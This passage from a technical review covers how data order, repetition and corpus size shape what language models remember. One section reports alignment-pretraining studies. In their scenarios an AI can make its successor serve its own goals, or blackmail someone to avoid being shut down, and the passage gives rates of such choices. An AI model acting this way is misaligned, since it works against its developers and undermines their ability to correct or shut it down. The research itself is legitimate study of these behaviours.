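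By the end, that point is one of about 211 in its group and has almost no effect on the group's average. By most measures of memory the method has forgotten it, but the result would have been different without it because of the choice it forced. Neural networks also have many possible solutions, so an early text could in principle affect a training run in the same way. But this example was carefully set up so that one point decides the outcome, and Jagielski and colleagues found no sign that attacks on real networks could exploit such an effect.

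In the second case, the observer knows all the training data and their order. The researchers trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing in a fixed order. The observer could then repeat the training with and without a given picture and see which version matched the finished model. For pictures used in the fifth epoch, this worked 97 percent of the time even after 95 epochs. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to small random differences in the hardware's calculations.

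They also proved that such a trace lasts forever in their running-average problem. If two copies of the model receive the same later data, the gap between them keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap shrinks by a fifth at every step, so after 100 steps it is about two ten-billionths (0.8¹⁰⁰) of its original size. Someone could use a difference that small to prove that a model read a text, but it will not noticeably change the model's behavior.

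### Influence at different moments of training

A document's lasting influence is the difference between the finished model and the one that training would have produced without it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define this for a text that the model reads at step s. They imagine removing the text from that step, leaving the rest of the run unchanged, and comparing the final losses on some unseen text v:

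influence = loss on v without the text − loss on v with the text

A positive value means the text helped. Older methods, known as influence functions, use only the finished model, so they give identical texts the same score wherever they occur in the training run.

Repeating the run for every text would cost too much, so the researchers estimate the influence:

influence ≈ η_s · g_vᵀ · [∏_{k>s} (I − η_k H_k)] · g_s

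Here g_s is the gradient from the text when the model reads it, g_v is the gradient from the unseen text at the end of training, and I is the identity matrix. H_k describes how sharply the loss on batch k curves in each direction. Like the shrinking factors in AdamW's update weight, the product shrinks an update, but by different amounts in different directions. In a direction where ηH is 0.001, 2,000 later steps leave about 14 percent of the update, while all of it remains in a direction where the loss on the later batches has no curvature.

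Later text therefore erases an earlier update most when it affects the same parameters. The researchers give the example of an early document about quantum computing. If many later documents cover the subject, removing the early one makes little difference, because the model would have learned the same things anyway. If few others cover it, the early document keeps more of its influence.

They applied the method to Pythia 410M, trained on 1 percent of the Pile. Influence was very high briefly at the start, while the loss was dropping quickly. It was low through the early and middle part of the run, then rose steadily towards the end. They attribute the high start to large early gradients, which have a lasting effect because later gradients are much smaller. The scores are divided by the learning rate, so they overstate the actual influence of late batches when the learning rate decays.

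The method assumes plain gradient descent, although real runs use Adam or AdamW, and the researchers checked it against actual retraining only on a small image classifier. More direct support comes from a separate experiment in which a program chose training texts whose gradients matched those of a validation set, but only during certain parts of the run. Choosing texts this way in less than the first 4 percent of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. Choosing them this way early and late, and at random in the middle, gave nearly all of it. How the first few percent of the data is chosen can therefore matter a good deal, even if the model later forgets those texts.

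### Whether the middle of a run is special

In a 2026 essay, Biderman and colleagues cited evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training. The scores from Wang and colleagues suggest otherwise, since influence was low after the initial peak. But the two measures differ, and a model could easily absorb a text's details without getting better at predicting other text.

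Some experiments test this more directly by planting the same kind of material at different points in training. Jagielski and colleagues added random canaries to a small language model after 10, 50 and 90 percent of its single epoch and found no clear trend in how long they lasted. In their image classifier, pictures planted in epoch 20 of 90 were forgotten sooner than those planted later, but timing made little difference between epochs 40 and 80. Chang and colleagues found that their models gained about the same from a new passage at all three stages of training they tested.

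When Bergsma and colleagues placed code in different tenths of a training run, the best position changed with the learning-rate schedule. An apparent best stage may therefore reflect the schedule as much as the model's maturity, and a universal best stage in the middle of training looks unlikely.

### Reasoning data in pretraining

Developers often teach step-by-step reasoning after pretraining. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether starting earlier helps. At Nvidia, they pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. One version trained only on general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20 percent of the mixture was question-and-answer data with worked reasoning, taken from a small set of carefully chosen examples, a large and varied set of 336 billion tokens, or both. All four then went through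 supervised fine-tuning on the small set.

The table gives average scores. The two columns use different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| None, but twice as much fine-tuning data | 52.70 | 34.01 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, varied set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
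| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

Fine-tuning did not erase the benefit of the earlier data. Even with twice the fine-tuning data, the first model did not catch up with the weakest of the others. After reinforcement learning, the version pretrained on both sets averaged 56.66 on a group of hard tests, compared with 37.92 for the version without reasoning data.

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot replace early exposure to reasoning data, but the two stages used very different amounts of it. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, 20 percent of a trillion, while fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples. A fair test of timing would give both models the same total amount. The reasoning data was also mixed in throughout pretraining, so the experiment cannot show whether it helps more in the first half of pretraining or the second.

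In the last two rows of the table, adding the small set to pretraining did not raise the score after pretraining, but raised it by 4.25 points after fine-tuning. The researchers describe this as a latent benefit that fine-tuning unlocks. A simpler possible explanation is that the fine-tuning data was the same small set, so the model that had already seen it in pretraining may have relearned it more easily. Either way, a test straight after pretraining would have missed the difference.

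### Losing the wording and losing the effect

A model tends to lose the exact wording of a text first. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) compares recall (completing a text from a part of it) with recognition (identifying whether the model has read a text before). After one reading, models could usually recognize even texts that were very hard to distinguish from new ones. As they trained on other examples, recall fell steeply within the first ten updates and then more slowly, while recognition held up much better. This helps explain why Kuditipudi and colleagues could still find the training order in a model's likelihoods when it no longer showed in the model's output.

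A model can keep knowledge or a skill that a document helped to teach even after that document's influence drops to almost nothing, if other texts support what it learned. Wang and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and examined its predictions for a passage about a military video game. After the first epoch, the most influential training text was a passage about the history of war, even though the model had also read the video game passage itself. The model would have learned much of what it needed from related texts even if it had never read the video game passage.

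A fact that appears in only one document has no such support. In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, the gain faded as fast on reworded sentences as on the original ones, so the model lost the facts along with the wording. Any faint trace that remained might help show that the model had read the text, but it would be of little use to someone asking about the fact.

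## Whether timing matters for facts, beliefs and dispositions

Results on verbatim memory may not apply to what a model treats as true or how it tends to behave. These beliefs and tendencies usually depend on many texts. When the training data is shuffled, those texts are spread throughout the run, so later ones reinforce the same belief or tendency as the effect of earlier ones fades.

A simplified calculation shows how steady support works. Suppose each text that supports a claim raises the claim's log probability by g, this gain fades exponentially with a typical lifetime of L steps, and a supporting text arrives every d steps. The total gain then settles at about

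g · L / d

If g is 0.02, L is 5,000 and d is 100, the total is 1, fifty times what a single text adds. By the end of a 100,000-step run, the texts from the first half contribute almost nothing, but later texts have made up for the loss. If the supporting texts stop, the total falls to 0.14 after another 10,000 steps. Timing therefore matters most when the supply of texts changes, either because the world has changed or because a developer adds a block of documents at a chosen point.

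The same reasoning applies to conflicting claims. If nine texts give an old answer for every one that gives a new answer, a shuffled run keeps that ratio throughout training. A run in date order ends with texts from the period when the new answer has become common, so the model can come to favor the new answer even though fewer texts give it overall.

### Facts that change from year to year

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained two models of 6 billion parameters, each on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly saves large parts of the web. They trained one model on pages in random order and the other on pages ordered by year from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. The learning rate stayed constant in the main run. To get a finished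 model for each year, they branched off from the main run and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its value over 30,000 steps.

The test uses 7,167 facts from the public database Wikidata that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Each question names a year, as in this example: "Who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in 2024?" The answer is Charles Lee, and the wrong options include people who held the job in other years, such as James Borrego, the coach in 2019. The model has to rank the right answer above three others, so guessing would be correct about 25 percent of the time.

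The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on questions about 2024, although its training data ran to 2024. The date-ordered model did best on recent years. So when texts disagree, a model trained in date order tends to give the recent version of a fact, and one trained on shuffled data tends to give an older version. The table gives the accuracy of the date-ordered model and of an average of the yearly models that weights each year twice as much as the one before.

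| Year in the question | Final date-ordered model (%) | Weighted average of the yearly models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 32.3 |
| 2019 | 33.2 | 32.3 |
| 2020 | 32.4 | 31.7 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 2022 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 29.6 |

Fabre and colleagues suggest that models trained on shuffled data favor older answers because those answers are repeated across many web crawls. A fact from 2019 can appear in every crawl from 2020 to 2024, while a fact from late 2024 can appear only in the last few. Shuffled models had nearly the same profile across years after 2.5 trillion tokens as after 315 billion, so more training on the same mixture did not help. Several other open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, also did worse on more recent years.

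The date-ordered model lost less old knowledge than its optimizer settings would suggest. With the reported learning rate and weight decay, the update-weight formula gives text from 2025 almost 80 percent of the total weight in the final model, if the learning-rate decay falls within that year's text. Yet the model scored about 9 points above guessing on questions about 2018, compared with about 13 points on questions about 2025. A likely reason is that later pages still mention the older facts.

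Attempts to recover the rest failed. Averaging the yearly models lowered accuracy for every year, as the table shows. The researchers also replaced half of the text in the final 30,000 steps with educational pages from 2020. This slightly improved multiple-choice answers about older years but worsened answers about 2021 to 2025.

The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled model's pages covered only 2020 to 2024, while the date-ordered model had an extra year of pages that could mention events of 2024. That cannot explain the whole pattern, because each yearly model also did best on questions about the time just before its own data ended. Each yearly model was also trained on its newest text while the learning rate was falling, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a text last from the effect of seeing it during the decay. An older set of dated questions barely distinguished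 the models, with scores between 1.5 and 10 percent. The date-ordered and shuffled models scored about the same on general benchmarks.

The advantage of recent text also depended on how much of it there was. When the date-ordered model had to write its own answers about 2024, its score for overlap with the correct answer was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

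Data order may also affect how easily later training can change a fact. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares 110-million-parameter models pretrained on data in date order or shuffled order. The date-ordered model needed 53 further training steps to replace a known answer with a new one, while the shuffled model needed 89. Learning an additional fact took 38 steps for the date-ordered model and 57 for the shuffled one. A stretch of shuffled text mixes many years, so the year helps a model predict the next record much more than it does in date-ordered text. The shuffled model may therefore tie its answers more closely to particular years, which could make them harder to replace.

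A different kind of evidence comes from *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), which uses models trained on web text from different years to measure how unevenly those years support a piece of knowledge. Its score for a test question is

temporal variability = standard deviation of the loss across those models / average loss

The study then follows six other models through pretraining. Scores on questions with high and low variability improved at similar rates early on, but scores on those with high variability improved faster later. Final scores were higher on the high-variability questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points after correcting for guessing. These results show when models acquire such knowledge in ordinary runs, but the study did not move any texts, so it did not test whether placing them late would help.

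### Documents about how AI systems behave

Dispositions differ from dated facts because a model can learn about both good and bad conduct without one replacing the other. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model acts when a prompt identifies it as an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on 50 billion tokens of long documents, higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions.

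The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it conflicts with what the people responsible for the AI want. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or the AI's own. For the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents per scenario showing aligned choices and about as many showing misaligned ones. These documents were written as research papers, news reports, lectures and stories, and explained why the AI acted as it did. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

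Without added documents, the model chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of the article-based scenarios. Adding aligned documents as about 1 percent of the training text lowered this to 9 percent, and adding misaligned ones raised it to 51 percent. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate from 45 to 31 percent. The aligned documents also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook scenarios, which those documents did not describe, while the misaligned documents left it at 40 percent.

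### Adding the documents at different stages

To test the effect of timing, Tice and colleagues also trained some models on the documents only in the late stages. Some of these models were trained on about 500 million tokens of the documents during mid-training. Others went through ordinary mid-training and then an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from the documents. Models trained on the documents throughout got about 5.5 billion tokens of them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices in the article-based scenarios. In the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

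| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, in mid-training only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned, in the extra stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, in mid-training only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
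| Misaligned, in the extra stage only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Before post-training, the documents had more effect the later they came, in both directions, even though the late versions used less than a tenth as many tokens. After post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout did best, just ahead of the one trained on them in the extra stage, and the mid-training version lost much of its advantage. That ranking did not always hold. Among models whose other data contained little discussion of AI, the extra stage gave the lowest rate after post-training without a system prompt (11.9 percent, against 15.6 for documents throughout), but documents throughout did better with the assistant prompt.

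Surprisingly, the model trained with misaligned documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model with no added documents. This held with all four prompts and on the textbook scenarios. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. This may be part of the explanation, but the model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, while the share of misaligned documents was unchanged. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup and have no clear explanation.

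The best clue to the early documents' effect comes from comparing models trained on the documents throughout with models trained on them only in mid-training. Adding 5 billion tokens of aligned documents to pretraining lowered the rate after post-training from 24.2 to 13.2 percent, and adding as many misaligned documents lowered it from 44.6 to 26.9 percent. Early text about AI conduct may have made post-training more effective, whichever behavior the text described. But the models trained on documents throughout came from separate pretraining runs, and the researchers ran each condition only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The reported error ranges cover only changes in the wording and order of the options.

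The experiment cannot show whether early documents have a lasting effect on their own, because no model read the documents in pretraining and then stopped receiving them before mid-training. The late stages also differed from pretraining in more than timing. The learning rate had fallen to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining, but it restarted at 0.000225, three quarters of the original peak, for mid-training and again for the extra stage. Documents in these stages were therefore not trained on at the very low learning rates that can make late data ineffective. In the extra stage, the documents also made up half of every batch for only about 240 steps, instead of about 1 percent.

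Tice and colleagues found that mid-training on about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include friendly AI characters, had much less effect than mid-training on documents based on the test scenarios. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on a separate personality test. The main result is therefore good evidence that millions of closely targeted documents can change a model's choices in short scenarios, but much weaker evidence about ordinary text that happens to mention AI.

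In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied only when safety data was introduced. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data at the beginning, after 20 percent of the run or after 60 percent. The data included examples of refusals and harmful pages rewritten to explain the dangers. A fourth model trained only on text rated safe, as did the two later-start models until the safety data was added.

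The best time to start adding safety data depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, starting after 20 or 60 percent of the run gave the safest models, both before and after instruction training. Starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that discards continuations the model is likely to label as unsafe. A later start meant less safety data in total, so the good results at 20 and 60 percent did not come from a larger amount. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, the added data continued to the end of the run, so the effect of early data alone remains untested.

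### Whether the effects last through further training

Results conflict on how firmly pretraining fixes a disposition. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study of teaching models values about animals, cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behavior but leaves behavior from pretraining much more intact. Tice and colleagues tested whether their finished models would return to their pretraining behavior by fine-tuning them on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, made all the models more broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on aligned documents.

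OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a larger-scale replication that found narrower effects. OpenAI trained one version of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, a second version on the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, they still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study.

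In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of documents mostly had similar effects, and both made the model at least as aligned as the version without them. In tests where the model acted through tools, the three versions had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment may make the topic more salient, so later training can correct the behavior more easily. This explanation would also fit the odd result in *Alignment Pretraining*. The replication inserted documents at only one point, and OpenAI notes that earlier insertion might work better.

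Anthropic reports more success with its own training documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems acting well. They then trained the models on example conversations. In a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning. The researchers think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation, and that these documents improve those expectations.

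However, the same study found that much less text can have a large effect later in training. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced the average misalignment rate on three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent. The conversations did not closely resemble the tests. Neither experiment compared the same material at different points in training, so they are stronger evidence that well-chosen data matters than that timing does.

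Training on documents may also help later training generalize. Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its written behavioral rules, then fine-tuned it on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of the desired behavior. Misalignment rates were lower than with fine-tuning alone at every number of examples tested.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that this help can disappear when the later examples contradict the documents. They used models with up to about 110 billion parameters and up to 1 billion tokens of mid-training. In their main setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following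 the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

When they then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases that clearly favored the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The reverse experiment, with documents about saving money and a few examples that favored the charter, lowered the share of cheapest choices from 92 to 46 percent. The conflicting examples came last, but they also demonstrated the exact task, while the documents mostly described it. The researchers did not swap the order, so it is unclear how much of the examples' influence came from timing.

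The documents had only a limited effect on behavior that the later examples left out. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, earlier documents about the whole charter raised the largest model's adherence to the other two from 19 to 53 percent. In a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, it rose from 26 to 37 percent. The gain shrank further when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Most conditions were run only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

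The conflicting examples changed the model's choices but barely affected its knowledge of the charter's clauses, and its outputs still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. In a related test with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

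## What an author can expect for one document

The author of an ordinary web page or essay cannot choose when a model trains on it, as developers can with documents they write for their own models. Other people decide whether the text enters the training data and how often the model trains on it, and its place in the training run is mostly a matter of chance.

### Decisions between publication and an update

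*Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 web crawls, and 3.15 billion of them, or 1.2 percent, reached the pretraining mixture. Many of the rejected documents were duplicates, so a distinct page had better odds. About a third of the pages left after deduplication reached the mixture.

| Decision | What usually settles it | What an author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Whether the crawler finds the page and may copy it | Publish openly and allow crawlers |
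| Filtering | Language, length, repetition, spam and sometimes topic | Write plain, well-formatted text |
| Deduplication | Which of several copies the pipeline prefers | Appear in a preferred source |
| Upsampling | A quality score, or the number of copies on the web | Influence it a little, through style or reposts |
| Shuffling | A random number generator | Nothing |
| Selection for the final phase | Source, quality score and chance | Appear in a source that developers curate |

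Crawling is the easiest of these to influence. The Allen Institute's crawler for scientific PDFs obeys robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should not visit. It also does not bypass paywalls, so a paywalled paper may be absent from this source.

Filters can reject a good page because of its subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text related to biological weapons makes a model safer. Its stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, including "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". The filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, which could easily have included a harmless page about vaccines.

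Presentation can also matter. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model from the LLM360 project, describes a filter that takes account of headings, lists, tables and link density. About 22 percent of the web pages passed it. The developers then made another version of the selected pages, with questions and answers from a language model added at the end, so that K2-V2 could train on the same page in more than one form.

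In *Olmo 3*, a page's quality score ranks it only against other pages on the same topic. The developers trained the classifier that assigns this score to favor text that resembles conversations with AI assistants and simple explanations from Reddit. A clear explanatory essay probably has an advantage over an equally good one in a denser style, but its author cannot see the score.

### Copies and curated sources

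A text can have many copies on the web without any effort by its author. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same project, notes that people repost well-regarded articles and that crawlers save the same page at different times. Boilerplate can also appear millions of times, so the number of copies is only a weak sign of quality, and removing all duplicates loses that information.

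The *K2-V2* pipeline removes near-copies of a page, then uses the number it found to decide how often to repeat the remaining page, so reposts can increase the number of times a model trains on an essay. The *Olmo 3* pipeline instead repeats pages according to their quality score, regardless of the number of copies.

Deduplication also leaves some copies behind. *Olmo 3* removed most repeats of passages at least 500 bytes long, roughly 80 words of English, so a shorter quotation can survive on every page that includes it. Several copies of a longer quotation can survive too, because *Olmo 3* searched 57 parts of the corpus separately.

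Slightly altered copies of a passage still strengthen a model's memory of it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten copies of a passage and replaced four tokens in the altered copies. The score on a membership test, where 0.5 is guessing, fell only from 0.90 with exact copies to 0.87. Spreading the changes evenly through a passage can also hide the copies from software that looks for long identical stretches.

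Removing duplicates still reduces memorization overall, by about ten times according to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and found that deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. A widely quoted paragraph may therefore appear in the training data many times even when its source essay appears only once.

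Authors can improve their chances by publishing in sources that developers collect separately. The *K2-V2* mixture includes arXiv, PhilPapers (philosophy papers), PubMed, Wikipedia, StackExchange and Hacker News. When the same text appears in one of these and in a general web crawl, the pipeline keeps the curated copy. One version of Wikipedia appends the opening summaries of linked articles to each article, so the summary of a much-linked article appears many times.

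But curated collections can be out of date. *Olmo 3*'s web crawls run to the end of 2024, while its arXiv collection ends in April 2023 and its Wikipedia copy in March 2023. Curated sources are also not always repeated in training. The *Olmo 3* mixture contains 2.4 times as many arXiv tokens as the original collection, but only about two thirds of the available Wikipedia tokens.

### Ordinary pages in the final phase

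General web text can also land late in training, because developers often mix it with curated data to preserve broad abilities. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents. Half of the final phase of 50 billion tokens was web text from the same collection that the model had not yet read, about 20.5 million documents. If the model read a given page from this collection once, the chance that it did so in the final phase was

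20.5 / (410 + 20.5) ≈ 4.8 percent

No one had to judge the page especially valuable for this to happen.

The late position probably helped. The learning rate rose again at the start of the final phase and then fell to zero. If it returned to the reported peak of 0.0003, an average step in this phase had about 2.3 times the weight of an average pretraining step, according to the update-weight formula.

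The other half of the final phase consisted of curated sources, including Wikipedia, StackExchange and a collection of academic papers. The plan was to train on texts from these sources in this phase, rather than give each text a 5 percent chance of being included.

An ordinary web page had worse odds of entering the mid-training data for *Olmo 3*. Apart from a separate crawl focused on science and technology, the web pages in that data came only from the top 10 percent by quality score. The developers drew 18.3 million of the 965 million eligible pages, so even a highly rated page had only about a 2 percent chance of selection.

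### How much a random position is worth

Within a shuffled phase, every position is equally likely, but positions have different weights. For linear decay to zero, the earlier formula gives the weight of a page relative to the average as

relative weight = u · e^(−u²/2τ) / [τ · (1 − e^(−1/2τ))]

where u is the fraction of the run that remains and τ is the optimizer's timescale. With τ = 0.1, the denominator is 0.0993. A page read halfway through has a numerator of 0.143, so it gets 1.44 times the average weight. The highest value is 1.93, about 68 percent of the way through. A page in the first batch gets 0.07 times the average, and one in the very last batch gets almost nothing.

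About 32 percent of positions, those in the first 27 percent of the run and the last 5 percent, give a document less than half the average weight. Another 31 percent give more than 1.5 times the average, and the rest are in between.

The standard deviation is 65 percent of the average. If a page has n copies at independent random positions, good and bad draws partly cancel, and the relative spread falls to

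65% / √n

In the next table, a weight of 1 is the average for a single copy.

| Copies | Average total weight | Standard deviation | Spread relative to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.3 | 32% |
| 16 | 16 | 2.6 | 16% |
| 64 | 64 | 5.2 | 8% |

How much a single copy affects the finished model depends heavily on where it happens to fall in the training order. Timing matters much less for a text with 16 scattered copies. Copies that always occur together, such as two versions of an essay on one web page, fall at the same point in training, so they don't reduce this variation.

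Real runs can retain early and late updates less evenly. Bordt and colleagues estimated how much of each update survives weight decay in two finished models. In OLMo 7B, almost nothing remained of the updates from the first 40 percent of training. In Llama 3 405B, this was true of only the first 10 percent, assuming its developers used a weight decay of 0.1.

Update weight only approximates the effect of a text. When Bordt and colleagues varied the weight decay of a small model, the model forgot planted test questions at every setting faster than one would expect from the share of the updates that survived.

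Minimizer drift makes a document's effect depend more on its position in the training run. With drift strong enough to fit the code experiment by Bergsma and colleagues, a document has the most effect about 92 percent of the way through the run, where it improves the model's memory of its training text by 3.7 times the average amount. Anywhere in the first 57 percent, its effect is less than half the average. The relative spread in effect doubles to about 130 percent for one copy and 32 percent for 16 copies.

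### The same texts in a larger corpus

The main runs of *Hubble*, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, also tested how corpus size affects memorization. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with up to 256 copies of each, into two corpora of web text, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion. The copies totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

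On nearly all tests, memory rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to protect sensitive text. The same effect works against an author who wants a model to remember an essay.

The next table shows how many copies of a text the larger corpus had to contain to leave a detectable trace in the model. The score is the probability that a model has a lower loss on a randomly chosen planted text than on a comparable text it was not trained on, so 0.5 is chance. The book passages come from rarely downloaded books.

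| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the training data contains a single copy of a text, the test results are close to guessing in both models. The same comparisons gave scores from 0.48 to 0.55 in an 8-billion-parameter model that was not trained on any of these texts, so a score of 0.54 could be chance. Training on a text once can still have an effect, as Banaei and colleagues found, but this test is too coarse to show it reliably.

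The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar score. For example, book passages with 16 copies scored 0.73 in the larger model, as did passages with 64 copies in the smaller one.

Dilution has more than one cause in this experiment. With 16 copies, the average gap between copies grew from 3,000 to about 15,000 steps, giving the model more time to forget each one. The peak learning rate and weight decay stayed the same while the number of steps rose fivefold, so τ fell from about 0.5 to 0.1. With these settings, the formula gives the average copy in the longer run about 31 percent of the weight it had in the shorter one. A developer who retuned the optimizer for the longer run might see a different amount of dilution.

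Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern with test questions. Twelve copies of a question raised the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter model by 18 percentage points when it trained on about 5 billion tokens. With about 37 billion tokens, the gain was too small to detect.

Increasing model size along with the corpus can offset this. When Bordt and colleagues held training at about 20 tokens per parameter, four copies raised accuracy by 6 points at 124 million parameters and by 16 points at 1.6 billion. Many recent models use far more tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, for example, was trained on about 850 per parameter in pretraining alone.

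### Position compared with copies and corpus size

The effects below use different measures, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Change | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 16 copies | 14 times the gain per token | Banaei and colleagues, papers in mid-training |
| Five times as much training text | Average weight of each copy falls to 31% | Calculated from the settings of Wei and colleagues |
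| From an average to the best position | 1.9 times the weight, or 3.7 times the effect with drift | Calculated for τ = 0.1 and linear decay |
| From an average position to the first batch | 0.07 times the weight | Calculated for τ = 0.1 and linear decay |
| Eight times as many parameters | Similar to four times as many copies | Membership scores from Wei and colleagues |

Moving a page from an average position to the best one increases its update weight slightly less than adding a second copy would. A bad position can take away nearly all of a single copy's weight, so a page with one copy can lose more weight by chance than it can gain.

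Pages differ much more in how many copies they get than in how much weight each copy's position carries. In *Olmo 3*'s example of upsampling, the model reads a top-rated page seven times and a low-rated page not at all. Under the simplified schedule above, seven scattered copies have an average total weight of 7. Even a total two standard deviations below that average is 3.6, nearly twice the maximum for a single copy. Filtering and upsampling therefore usually matter more than the shuffle.

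The larger the corpus, the smaller each page's share of training. A page of 1,000 tokens is about one part in 5.9 billion of *Olmo 3*'s pretraining mixture, and its average share of the update weight is about the same. The best position in the training order only doubles that share.

The spacing of copies also matters. Bordt and colleagues grouped test questions by the average position of their copies. Accuracy rose least for questions whose copies came mostly early and most for those with copies spread evenly through the run. In *Hubble*, copies placed only in the last quarter of training had a stronger effect than spread-out copies, but random placement rarely puts every copy in the last quarter. An author whose text appears in many separate places is likely to get fairly even spacing without trying.

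### A new draw with each new model

When developers train a new model from random parameters, they normally assemble and shuffle the data again. A page read in the first week of one run may come up near the end of the next. The new data may also contain more or fewer copies of the page, or none. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute replaced its earlier collection of academic papers with a new set of PDFs and switched to a different collection of mathematical web pages.

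Good and bad positions tend to even out over several models. If ten separately trained models each process a page once under the schedule above, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one does so at a position with more than 1.5 times the average weight. The extra weight benefits only users of the models that process the page at such a position.

The draws are independent only if the developers use a new order for each model. The Pythia models all read the same batches in the same order, so a page that had a poor position in one had it in all of them. In *Hubble*, the smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one, so an ordinary page from the smaller corpus falls in the first fifth of the longer run.

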